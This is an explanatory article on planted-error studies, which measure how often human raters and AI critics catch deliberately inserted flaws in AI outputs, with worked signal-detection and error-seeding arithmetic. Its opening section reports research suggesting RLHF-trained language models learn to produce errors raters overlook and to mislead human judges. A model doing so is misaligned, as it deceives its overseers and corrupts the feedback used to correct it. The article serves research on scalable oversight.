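# Planted-error studies: measuring how often raters catch flaws in AI outputs

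## Why researchers plant errors and how such a study works

A planted-error study is an experiment that measures how well people or AI systems find mistakes in a piece of work, such as a program, a summary or a proof. The experimenter deliberately adds a mistake to the work and records what it is and where it is. Evaluators who have not seen that record then review the work. Their detection rate is the share of planted errors they report. Software engineers used the same method in the 1970s, under the names "error seeding" and "bebugging", to judge how thoroughly a team had tested a program. AI researchers have adopted it because they train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, and a model can learn to repeat mistakes that people overlook.

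### Rater feedback as a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters, often paid contractors, read several answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those marks, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) calls RLHF a central framework for fitting language models to human preferences, and notes that it relies on noisy and subjective feedback. For some tasks, a program can instead check a sum or run the tests for a piece of code, and developers can reward whatever passes. But *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that many realistic language tasks have no reliable checker, so developers tend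 to fall back on human judgement. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, though such data can come from other models as well as from people.

In RLHF, raters are the only source of information about whether an answer is true. Suppose a model writes two summaries of a report, one accurate but clumsy, the other fluent but with a wrong figure. A rater who misses the wrong figure will probably prefer the fluent summary, and training then makes summaries like it more likely. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warned that models may in this way learn to produce errors that people "systematically fail to notice". OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) described ChatGPT's mistakes as growing subtler and the raters' comparisons as growing harder. *Automated alignment is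 harder than you think* (2026) extends the worry to research written by AI agents, arguing that because training has shaped the work to look correct to human judges, the remaining errors are likely to be ones that human review won't catch. Giving raters more time does not necessarily help. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a finding that raters with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in summaries.

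It is harder to say how much damage this does in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and had people judge the outputs under a time limit. On a reading-comprehension task, raters approved 41.0% of wrong answers before one version of the training and 65.1% after it, while the model barely became more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll blame much of this on bugs in the training set-up. The reward model was never given the story the questions were about, and the model in training was given so little of it that they estimate 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed for an answer. When they restored the text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% in the one setting they reran. They did not repeat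 the experiments with people, and they agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The effect of that incentive under ordinary training depends partly on how much raters miss, so that needs to be measured.

### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many errors an ordinary output contains, so if a rater reports four bugs in a batch of code, those may be all the bugs or a tenth of them. The rater's confidence is a poor guide to how many were missed. In an experiment described in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. A more expert reviewer could check the rater, but experts miss things too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers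 of psychology papers by planting 100 errors in ten papers, rather than using human peer review as the standard, because the quality of human review varies so widely.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in published AI papers. People reviewed all 316 possible mistakes it flagged in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2%. Reviewing flags measures precision without planted errors, but it can't show how many mistakes the checker missed. To estimate that, the researchers inserted 90 mistakes of their own, and the checker found 60.0% of them.

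In 1972, the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed using planted errors to estimate how many natural errors remain. Natural errors are those the author made without being asked to. As *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes his method, one member of a testing team seeds a program with errors, another looks for them, and the second member's success rate is used to estimate how many unseeded errors are still in the program. With the figures above, if the checker also finds 60% of natural mistakes, then 263 confirmed mistakes imply about 438 (263 / 0.6) in the 60 papers, of which about 175 remain unfound. This estimate is too low if the checker finds a smaller share of natural mistakes than of planted ones.

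Planting errors also helps researchers tell valid criticisms from invalid ones. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, showed people model-written critiques (lists of problems) of short summaries and found that they reported more flaws. Because people might have been accepting bad suggestions, the researchers had the writers of some deliberately misleading summaries record the flaw they intended, then check whether other people's critiques covered it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a code-reviewing model called CriticGPT and planted bugs for similar reasons. Raters' preferences between critiques depend partly on style, and raters struggle to verify obscure claims and to notice what a critique leaves out. Many ordinary answers also contain no severe error, so they are poorly suited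 to testing critiques. Raters agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a specific bug.

### One item from start to finish

The procedure is easiest to follow on a single item, here an imaginary one and simpler than most real ones. A user asks a model for a Python function that returns the average of every run of `window` consecutive numbers in a list. The model answers correctly:

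```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    means = []
    for i in range(len(values) - window + 1):
        means.append(sum(values[i:i + window]) / window)
    return means
```

For the list 2, 4, 6, 8 and a window of 2, the function returns 3, 5 and 7.

The experimenter or a contractor now plants the error by deleting the `+ 1` from the line that begins with `for`. The loop stops one step early, so the function returns 3 and 5 but omits the 7. It does not crash, and the numbers it does return are right. The unedited function becomes the clean copy, meaning the output without the planted error.

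Whoever made the edit then writes a reference description, such as "The loop ends one step too soon, so the average of the last group is missing." McAleese and colleagues asked their contractors to explain each bug as if they had caught it in code review, which gives the description the same form as the critiques graders will compare with it. Someone should also confirm that the edit does harm. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of whether AI models can detect flaws in the design of machine-learning experiments, had reviewers compare the original and altered designs side by side and pick the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the flaw was and judged it valid, ambiguous or invalid.

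A rater who has seen neither the clean copy nor the description gets the user's request and the altered function, and writes a critique. Say it contains these comments:

- The output is one value short, because the last group never gets averaged.
- The function adds up the whole window afresh at every step, which is slow on long lists.
- The slice takes one number too many.

The comment about the short output names the planted error, so the item counts as a hit. Without that comment it would count as a miss, however good the rest of the critique. The remark about speed is true but hardly matters for a function like this one; researchers call such a complaint a nitpick. The claim about the slice is wrong, because a Python slice leaves out its end position. It is a false alarm, a reported problem that does not exist. (McAleese and colleagues write "hallucinated bug" for the same thing, and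 "fake problem" on their rating form.)

Somebody has to decide whether a critique names the planted bug. In their CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues asked graders "Did this critique point out the particular problem described just above?", to be answered on a scale from 1 (definitely missed) to 7 (definitely included). Many comments fall in between. For example, "check the loop bounds" would point to the right line without saying what is wrong with it, so whether it counted as a hit would depend on how strict the grader was. The choice of grader matters too. The contractors who inserted the bugs in the CriticGPT study also compared critiques of the same code, so they could easily tell when a critique had caught their bug. They also tended to rate their own write-ups more generously than independent raters did. Litvak had a language model do the matching and spot-checked a few cases,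 which is cheaper but gives less assurance.

Raters also report real faults that nobody planted. The function above divides by zero if `window` is 0, even in the clean copy, because "clean" means only that the planted error is absent. A rater who reports the division by zero has found a real problem, so the report is neither a false alarm nor a hit. Saunders and colleagues counted such finds separately. People made 0.24 valid critiques per summary that the planter had not anticipated when they had model-written critiques to draw on, and 0.18 when they did not. Without this sorting, the extra comments can't be interpreted. The best system in Litvak's test caught 71 of the 100 planted errors but made 512 comments, and nobody has established how many of the others were right, so Litvak concludes that recall can now be measured but precision cannot.

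The clean copy goes to a different rater, since anyone who had seen one version would know where to look in the other. Suppose this rater also complains that the loop ends too soon. Here the complaint is a false alarm, and it casts some doubt on the earlier hit as well, because a person who suspects every loop of stopping early will catch this bug without having worked anything out. For this reason a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, gives both: experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Had they objected to 44% of the correct outputs too, their catch rate would have carried no information about their ability to tell the two apart. (Signal detection theory separates that ability, called sensitivity, from mere readiness to complain, which it calls the criterion.)

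Some experimenters compare marks rather than comments. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked an unchanged project and seven copies of it, each with one planted error. The unchanged project averaged 95%. One copy got 90% after a latitude adjustment was removed from its model but still described in the accompanying paper. Only made-up data lowered the mark substantially. Marks are quick to collect but ambiguous, because a grader may have overlooked the missing adjustment or noticed it and thought it minor. *EduPanel* found a related problem in people, who often disagreed with a planted error but did not change their own rating.

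### How planting differs from using tasks with known answers

Experimenters can also get a denominator without planting errors, by picking tasks whose answers are already known and letting the model make its own mistakes, as Wen and colleagues did. Their reading questions came with correct answers, and unit tests (automatic checks, 34 per problem on average) determined whether each program worked. Raters had three minutes for a question or ten for a program, and stated how confident they were that the output was correct. Approving a wrong output is a miss in the sense used above, but Wen and colleagues call it a false positive because they treat approval as the positive result.

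The main strength of this design is that its errors are natural. But its answer key shows only that an output is wrong, so a rater who rejects a broken program because of an imaginary fault is scored as correct. The experimenter also cannot set how severe the errors are or compare a flawed output with an otherwise identical version. With a planted error, the experimenter controls what is wrong and where. If raters treat the two versions of `moving_average` differently on average, the deleted `+ 1` is the only thing in the code that can explain the difference.

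Aurigemma and Panko used 75 spreadsheets that students had built from the same word problem. The problem had one correct solution, so they could trace every natural error to the cell where it arose. This gave them natural errors with known locations, and the total number of errors needed to calculate a detection rate. The method works only where there is a single correct solution, and much of what RLHF raters judge, such as advice, essays and open-ended code, has none.

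### What the evidence has to answer

The case for using planted errors to check human feedback depends on how often people catch them, whether AI critiques raise that rate without also raising false alarms, and whether people catch natural errors at a similar rate.

An improvement in detection can be misleading on its own. Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted the intended flaw in misleading summaries 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with model-written critiques. But McAleese and colleagues later observed that models that report more nonexistent bugs also tend to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one. Raters who trust such a model may therefore find more real flaws but also report more false ones.

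Planted errors may not represent natural ones well. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the bugs they inserted differ considerably from the errors models make. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot than a comparison set from ordinary ChatGPT answers, but that set included only bugs a rater had already caught, so it left out those raters usually miss. Aurigemma and Panko, drawing on older work in software engineering, add that people who plant errors tend to choose faults that are simple to define. Training on rater feedback instead rewards errors that raters miss, so the errors that remain may be ones that a person planting errors would never think of.

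## The arithmetic of hits, false alarms and missed errors

Raters who start reporting more planted errors may have become better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones, or they may only have become more willing to call an output flawed. Signal detection theory measures the first as sensitivity and the second as response bias. Green and Swets set out the theory for psychologists in an influential 1966 book, and *Detection theory* (Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman, 2021) still has a chapter on each measure. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, for example to how well listeners hear a faint tone. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists jury verdicts, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's later uses.

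### The two-by-two table

In the simplest planted-error study, a rater sees one output at a time and answers yes or no to the question of whether it contains an error. Some outputs have a planted error and the rest are clean copies, so each answer falls into one of four cells:

| | Rater reports an error | Rater reports no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output with a planted error | Hit | Miss |
| Clean copy | False alarm | Correct rejection |

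The hit rate, H, is the number of hits divided by the number of flawed outputs. The false-alarm rate, F, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean copies. The miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F, so neither adds information beyond H and F.

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only one kind of item. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 faces they studied may remember every face or none. Similarly, if a study shows raters only flawed outputs, a rater who flags all of them may be able to detect the flaws or may just flag everything.

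The theory explains H and F by assuming that every output gives the rater some impression that something is wrong, called evidence. Flawed outputs give more evidence on average than clean ones, but the amounts overlap because some sound code looks odd and some broken code looks fine. The theory represents the evidence from each kind of output as a bell curve (a normal distribution). The rater sets a threshold, called the criterion, and reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds it. H is the share of the flawed curve above the criterion, and F is the share of the clean curve above it.

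Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. To find it we need the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. If raters complain about 10% of clean copies, the criterion must lie 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of the clean curve. In general it lies −z(F) above the clean centre and z(H) below the flawed one. Adding the two distances gives

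d' = z(H) − z(F).

A d' of 0 means that the rater cannot tell the two kinds of output apart. The position of the criterion, c, is its distance from the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

A positive c means the rater needs a lot of evidence before reporting a flaw, and a negative c means the rater reports flaws readily. Some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out, so comparing the sign of c across papers requires checking each paper's formula.

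### More hits, same sensitivity

Suppose that raters judge 100 flawed outputs and 100 clean copies on their own, and that a similar group then judges them with a model's critique to hand. The figures here are invented:

| | H | F | d' | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Assisted | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

For the unassisted raters, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so sensitivity (d') is about 1.03. For the assisted raters, z(0.65) is 0.39 and z(0.27) is −0.61, so d' is about 1.00. The hit rate rose by 25 points, but sensitivity did not rise. Only the criterion changed, dropping from 0.77 to 0.11.

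Unassisted raters with a d' of 1.03 would catch 66% of the errors if they lowered their criterion to 0.11, with false alarms on 27% of the clean copies. An instruction to report anything doubtful might be enough to cause that shift. A report that gave only the hit rates would nevertheless credit the critiques with a large improvement. If the assisted raters had caught 65% of the errors while still objecting to only 10% of the clean copies, their d' would have been 1.67, and the critiques would have helped them tell flawed copies from clean ones. The shift in this example is invented but plausible. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations lowered people's criterion in a word puzzle without a significant effect on d'.

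If a study reports only hits, readers can't tell whether raters became better at detecting flaws or just more willing to report them. Saunders and colleagues found that hits rose from 27% to 45% with model-written critiques. If the unassisted group had made the same complaints about 10% of clean copies and the assisted group about 21%, d' would be about 0.67 in both groups, and the whole gain would be a change of criterion. If the false-alarm rate had been 10% in both groups, d' would have risen from about 0.67 to about 1.16.

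Percentage correct gives a different result for the invented raters, though it looks like a more neutral summary. They judge 65% of the outputs correctly without help and 69% with it. H − F, another common measure, rises from 0.30 to 0.38. Both figures are accurate, and they rise because the unassisted raters were so reluctant to complain that they let many flawed outputs through. When half of all outputs are flawed, moving the criterion towards the middle produces more right answers. Wixted argues that any such score depends on a theory of how people decide, usually one its user has not noticed. He compares one person with an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.16 to another with 0.98 and 0.50. They score 84% and 74% correct, yet both have a d' of about 2.

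### What d' takes for granted

The formula for d' holds only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Equal width, or equal variance, is the more doubtful assumption. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that yes/no answers cannot test it, because a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates fits the equal-width model whether or not the widths are equal. It is doubtful here because planted errors range from glaring to almost invisible, so the evidence from flawed outputs may well vary more than the evidence from clean copies.

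For the invented raters, the assumed widths of the curves determine whether the critiques appear to raise or lower sensitivity. Sensitivity can be measured as the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output gives a rater more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen clean one. This chance is 0.5 for a rater who can't tell them apart and 1 for one who always can. If the curves are equally wide, it is 0.77 for the unassisted raters and 0.76 for the assisted ones. If the flawed curve is 1.25 times as wide as the clean one, the same four rates give 0.73 and 0.75. Either effect is small beside the 25-point rise in hits, but a study with figures like these should not report the direction of the effect as known.

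Experimenters can do better by asking raters how confident they are. If raters answer on a seven-point scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly flawed", the experimenter can count only the top rating as a complaint, then the top two, and so on. This gives six pairs of H and F from the same judgements, as though the raters had used six different criteria. Plotting H against F produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the chance described in the last paragraph. Plotted as z scores, the same points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the flawed one. A slope far from 1 rules out equal variance.

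Another option is to show the flawed output beside its clean copy and ask which is which. This is a forced choice, as in the *Tampered ML* comparisons of experimental designs. The rater picks whichever output looks worse and needs no criterion, so percentage correct is a fair measure of sensitivity. A d' of 1.03 corresponds to 77% of pairs correct. RLHF comparisons are similar, but the two answers usually differ in style and content as well, so a rater may notice the error and still prefer the answer that contains it.

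#### Rates of 0 and 1

A careful rater may raise no false alarms at all, and then the formula breaks down, because z(0) is minus infinity. Likewise, z(1) is plus infinity. One remedy, the log-linear correction, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of outputs behind each, so that

H = (hits + 0.5) / (number of flawed outputs + 1),

and likewise for F. Take a rater who catches 12 of 20 planted errors and objects to none of 20 clean copies. The corrected rates are 12.5/21, or 0.595, and 0.5/21, or 0.024, and d' comes to 2.22.

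According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common remedy replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs behind that rate, and leaves other rates unchanged. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared this rule with the log-linear correction by simulating observers with known d' values, running 10,000 experiments per combination of conditions. The log-linear correction was usually more accurate and always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could overestimate or underestimate it. Both were inaccurate for observers who said "yes" to nearly everything. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56.

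A correction cannot make up for a small sample. If the rater above had caught 120 of 200 planted errors and objected to none of 200 clean copies, the raw percentages would be the same, but the corrected d' would be 3.06 instead of 2.22. When a study reports no false alarms, its d' depends heavily on how many clean copies the raters saw.

Pooling raters gives larger counts, which is appealing when each contractor judges only a few items, but Stanislaw and Todorov advise against it unless the raters are alike in both sensitivity and criterion. For example, averaging the rates of Wixted's two people gives an H of 0.91 and an F of 0.33, and hence a d' of 1.78, although each of them has a d' of about 2.

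### When errors are rare

Planted-error studies often make about half the outputs flawed because this measures H and F efficiently. The prevalence of errors, meaning the share of outputs that contain one, may be far lower in ordinary use. An alarm can then be much less likely to indicate a real error, even if H and F stay the same.

Suppose that 5% of outputs are flawed. Out of 2,000 outputs, 100 contain an error and 1,900 don't. With the invented rates from above, the counts are:

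| | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unassisted | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Assisted | 65 | 513 | 11% |

In a test set where half the outputs were flawed, the same raters would have been right in 80% and 71% of their alarms. Writing p for prevalence, the general formula is

share of alarms that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

When a rater complains about an output, the odds that it is flawed rise by a factor of H/F, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 4 for the unassisted raters and about 2.4 for the assisted ones. At 5% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 19, so even a fourfold increase raises them only to 4 to 19, and most complaints are still false. This would be true even if raters stayed just as alert when errors were rare.

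A lower criterion can still be the right choice. The assisted raters catch 25 more errors and raise 323 more false alarms, or about 13 false alarms for each extra error. That ratio might be acceptable for code that controls a medical device, but it would be too high for a chatbot's restaurant tips. The share of approved outputs that contain an error is also slightly lower for the assisted raters, at 2.5% compared with 3.4% for the unassisted raters.

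Radiologists have a way to limit the false alarms that a low criterion produces. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that after researchers found that readings of the same X-ray differed partly because radiologists used different criteria, radiologists were told to go through all the images with a low criterion and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. A review team could do the same with AI outputs if the second look adds new information, such as the result of running the code. A reviewer who only rereads the same text in the same way will mostly repeat the same false alarms.

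### Critiques with many comments

The two-by-two table requires one answer per output, but a critique may contain no comments or a dozen, some right and some wrong. There is also no natural way to count correct rejections, because nobody can list every place where a critic could have complained but did not. Researchers therefore count false alarms per output instead of as a share of opportunities. A critic that writes 300 wrong comments on 100 outputs averages three false alarms per output.

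To count as a hit, a comment has to match the reference description of the error, including its location. Checking location alone is too generous. If a 20-line program has one faulty line and a critique flags eight lines at random, it will include the faulty line 40% of the time. Graders therefore also need to check whether the comment identifies the right problem.

Researchers in hearing and medical imaging faced the same difficulty and developed free-response ROC analysis to handle it. In medical imaging, for example, one scan may show several tumours, and a doctor may mark any number of spots. The experimenter plots the share of real targets that the viewer marks in the right place against the average number of wrong marks per image. Each point on the curve uses a different confidence cutoff, from counting only the marks the viewer is surest of to counting all of them. The same method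 works for critiques if the critic ranks its comments or gives a confidence for each.

#### How length produces hits

Longer critiques catch more planted errors even when the individual comments are no better. Suppose each comment has a probability of 0.15 of naming the planted error, independently of the others. A critique of n comments then misses it with probability 0.85ⁿ and catches it with probability 1 − 0.85ⁿ. For simplicity, suppose also that every comment that doesn't name the planted error is wrong:

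| Comments per critique | Chance of catching the planted error | False alarms per output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 28% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 48% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 73% | 6.8 |

A critic that writes eight comments and one that writes two can make equally good comments and still score 73% and 28%, and all four rows lie on a single free-response curve. To claim that one critic is more able than another, a researcher has to compare them at the same number of false alarms per output, or at least at the same length. In Litvak's test of AI reviewers, where each paper held ten planted errors, the system that caught most of them averaged about 51 comments a paper.

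Real comments are not independent. A critic that has misunderstood what a program is for will probably get many of its comments wrong, so extra length would add fewer hits than the table suggests. Critics that put their best comment first would also gain less from each one they add. Both effects reduce the inflation from extra length but don't eliminate it.

Clean copies let us check directly for lucky hits. If a critic reports a missing `+ 1` in 60% of its critiques of the broken `moving_average` function and in 25% of its critiques of the intact one, the 60% overstates how often it detected the error.

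The 25% is also the right F for calculating d' from critiques, because H and F must refer to the same event. If they don't, the result is meaningless. For example, if a critic names the planted error in 40% of flawed outputs and complains about anything at all in 50% of clean copies, using those rates as H and F gives a d' of −0.25, which would normally mean that the critic does worse than chance.

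### Where nitpicks go

Nitpicks, complaints that are true but trivial, do not belong in any cell of the table, and where a study counts them can change its result. The unassisted raters name the planted error in 40 of 100 flawed outputs and raise false alarms on 10 of 100 clean copies. If they also offer only a nitpick on half of the remaining outputs in each group, that makes 30 flawed outputs and 45 clean ones with only a nitpick.

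The same ratings give different values of d' depending on how the researcher scores nitpicks. If the researcher ignores them, H and F are 0.40 and 0.10 and d' is 1.03, as before. If any complaint counts as reporting an error, H and F rise to 0.70 and 0.55, and d' falls to 0.40. An inconsistent researcher might count nitpicks on flawed outputs as hits, because the rater did find fault with the output, but not count nitpicks on clean copies as false alarms, because they are true. Then H is 0.70, F is 0.10 and d' is 1.81.

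Comparisons between critics can even change direction. Imagine that two critics each review 100 flawed outputs and each catch 60 of the planted errors. Critic A also makes 200 nitpicks and 40 false claims. Critic B makes 40 nitpicks and 120 false claims. The share of comments that count as right is then:

| Treatment of nitpicks | Critic A | Critic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As hits | 87% | 45% |
| As false alarms | 20% | 27% |
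| As a third class, left out of the share | 60% | 33% |

Critic A's claims are usually true but often trivial, while Critic B focuses more on important flaws but makes three times as many false claims. Counting nitpicks as hits rewards a critic for padding, and would teach it to pad if the score were used in training. Counting them as false alarms treats a remark about a variable name as no better than an invented bug, although only the invented bug could lead a rater to reject sound work. It makes more sense to report nitpicks as a third class with their own rate per output, so that readers can decide how much they matter. The drawback is that graders may disagree about whether something is a nitpick or a minor error.

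A third response category, such as "not sure", matters less when raters use it equally often for both kinds of item. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked people whether their teammates in a text chat had been humans or AI agents, and allowed "not sure" as an answer. People correctly labelled 31.7% of the AI agents as AI and wrongly labelled 27.6% of the humans as AI, for a d' of 0.117, which is close to no discrimination. Those percentages count "not sure" as not saying "AI". Dropping the unsure answers gives a d' of about 0.12, and counting them as "AI" gives about 0.09. The choice makes little difference because people were unsure about 16% of the agents and 17% of the humans. Nitpicks would be similarly uninformative if a rater found trivial faults everywhere, but researchers can only detect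 this if they record nitpicks separately for flawed outputs and clean copies.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

So far the calculations have dealt with planted errors, whose number the experimenter knows. Harlan Mills's error-seeding method extends them to natural errors. If a reviewer finds both kinds at the same rate, then

natural found / natural errors = planted found / planted,

and rearranging gives

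natural errors = natural found × planted / planted found.

Say an experimenter plants 20 errors in a large program. A reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 9 natural errors. The estimate is 9 × 20 / 12 = 15 natural errors, so 6 remain undiscovered.

The estimate of natural errors depends on the assumption that they are as easy to catch as planted ones. The reviewer caught 60% of the planted errors. If they catch natural errors only half as often, at 30%, then 9 finds imply 9 / 0.30 = 30 natural errors rather than 15, and 21 remain. The reviewer's results can't be used to detect this mistake, because 12 planted and 9 natural finds are compatible with either total. Testing the assumption requires studies that measure how often reviewers catch both kinds of error.

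Even if planted and natural errors are equally easy to catch, 20 planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 might have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78% (95% confidence interval). With 9 natural finds, that range alone puts the estimated number of natural errors between 12 and 23, and chance variation in the 9 finds adds more uncertainty. Those finds also need to be checked, because if 3 of them are false alarms, the estimate drops from 15 to 10.

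Ecologists use the same arithmetic, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose they tag 20 fish, return them to the lake and later catch 21 fish, 12 of them tagged. If tagged and untagged fish are equally likely to be caught, the lake holds about 21 × 20 / 12 = 35 fish, 15 of them untagged. The tagged fish correspond to planted errors, and the later catch corresponds to the reviewer's 12 planted and 9 natural finds. Equal catchability is harder to defend for errors than for fish, because the tagged fish came from the lake, whereas someone invented the planted errors.

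Capture-recapture also works without planted errors. Two reviewers search the same program separately, and the errors that one finds serve as the tags. If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10 and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. This method uses only natural errors, but its estimate is too low when some are hard for everybody to find. Suppose a program has 10 obvious errors, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each catches 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 11 errors, and about 8.3 of those are found by both. The estimate is then about 15, half the true total of 30, because the reviewers' agreement on the obvious errors makes the search look more thorough than it was.

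Error seeding gives an accurate estimate for this mixture only if reviewers catch planted errors at the same average rate as natural ones. If the planter uses the same proportions, one obvious error for every two subtle ones, a reviewer catches about 37% of the planted errors, and the 11 natural errors found give a correct estimate of 30 in total. If the planter makes only obvious errors, the reviewer catches 90% of them, and the same 11 natural errors give an estimate of 12.

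## How errors are planted and how their subtlety is graded

In the last seeding example, the estimate of natural errors was 12 instead of 30 because the planter had made only obvious errors. Detection rates also depend on how obvious the planted errors are. A reviewer who catches 90% of them may be very good, or the errors may have been easy, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the errors were made.

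Researchers have paid people to write flawed work or add flaws to a model's work, and have had models add flaws to sound work. They have also proposed training models to plant errors that critics miss.

### People who write flawed work

In the study by Saunders and colleagues, contractors read a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and summarised one aspect of it, such as the setting. For the experiment on finding flaws, the contractor who had written an honest summary also wrote a misleading one. The misleading summary had to be clearly and seriously wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to recognise.

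The researchers wanted different kinds of flaw. An accuracy flaw contradicts the passage, preferably on a point that is hard to find or only implied. A coverage flaw leaves out an important detail that readers easily overlook. If a story reveals in one late sentence that the narrator is the killer, a summary that calls him a witness has an accuracy flaw, and a list of suspects that omits him has a coverage flaw. The contractor usually recorded only one intended critique per summary, since the flaw was supposed to be hard to spot.

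The writer of a deliberately flawed summary knows exactly what is wrong with it, so their description of the flaw is a reliable reference. But this method doesn't produce a clean copy that is identical except for the flaw. The honest summary answers the same question with different wording and content, so a rater may treat the two differently for reasons unrelated to the flaw.

How hard the flaw is to find also depends on the passage's length. In the experiment, passages ran from 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, or roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and raters were told to read only as much as they needed. If a summary contradicted one sentence in the middle of the passage, a rater could miss the flaw by never reaching that sentence. The same flaw in a summary of a 200-word passage would probably have fooled far fewer raters.

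### People who edit a model's output

For CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers that were at least half Python by line count from the model's training pipeline, and kept only the largest block of code from each. Contractors then edited the code to introduce subtle bugs, a step the researchers call tampering, and wrote reference descriptions of the bugs. The study therefore has a copy of each block without the planted bugs. The rest of the edited code is as ChatGPT wrote it, so it is closer to what models produce than code from an existing collection of bugs would be.

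Contractors also had to show that the bug was not too easy. They ran a critic on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This is a fairly weak requirement. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. Requiring the critic to miss the bug all three times would lower that to (1 − q)³.

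| Critic's chance of catching the bug per attempt | Passes if missed at least once in three | Passes if missed three times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 97% | 34% |
| 50% | 88% | 13% |
| 80% | 49% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.1% |

The rule removes few bugs other than those the critic catches nearly every time, and the researchers did not strictly enforce it. They still report that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler, both for critics and for the research team. Contractors may have learned what the critic tended to catch and changed what they planted, in which case this practice mattered more than the filter.

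Filtering errors through a critic also makes that critic look worse than an equally good one. Suppose that critics A and B each catch 60% of bugs overall. A catches 90% of arithmetic bugs and 30% of text-handling bugs, while B catches 30% and 90%. If a planter makes equal numbers of both kinds and keeps only those that A misses at least once in three attempts, 27% of the arithmetic bugs and 97% of the text-handling bugs remain. A will catch about 43% of the remaining bugs and B about 77%.

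McAleese and colleagues changed the contractors' critic twice during the project. Contractors planted many of the bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT, and the test set came from the same process. These bugs therefore don't allow a neutral comparison of the two models, and it is hard to say which model is at the greater disadvantage. People probably have an advantage over both models, because the process filtered out bugs that the models found easy but not bugs that people find easy.

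### Models that edit sound work

A model can plant errors in bulk, which is faster than paying people to do it. In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in translations of mathematics from English into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean rejects a theorem that breaks its grammar, but it cannot check whether the theorem means the same as the English sentence it came from. The researchers wanted examples of the errors of meaning that get through, to train a model to diagnose them.

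They first read roughly 2,000 mismatched pairs of English and Lean statements and sorted the errors into 28 categories. Some errors change the mathematical content, for instance by replacing "there exists" with "for every". Others change the conditions, such as by omitting the requirement that a number be positive. The remaining categories cover places where Lean computes something other than what the notation suggests. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, for example, so 3 − 5 equals 0. When an error fits several categories, they use a fixed order of priority to choose one.

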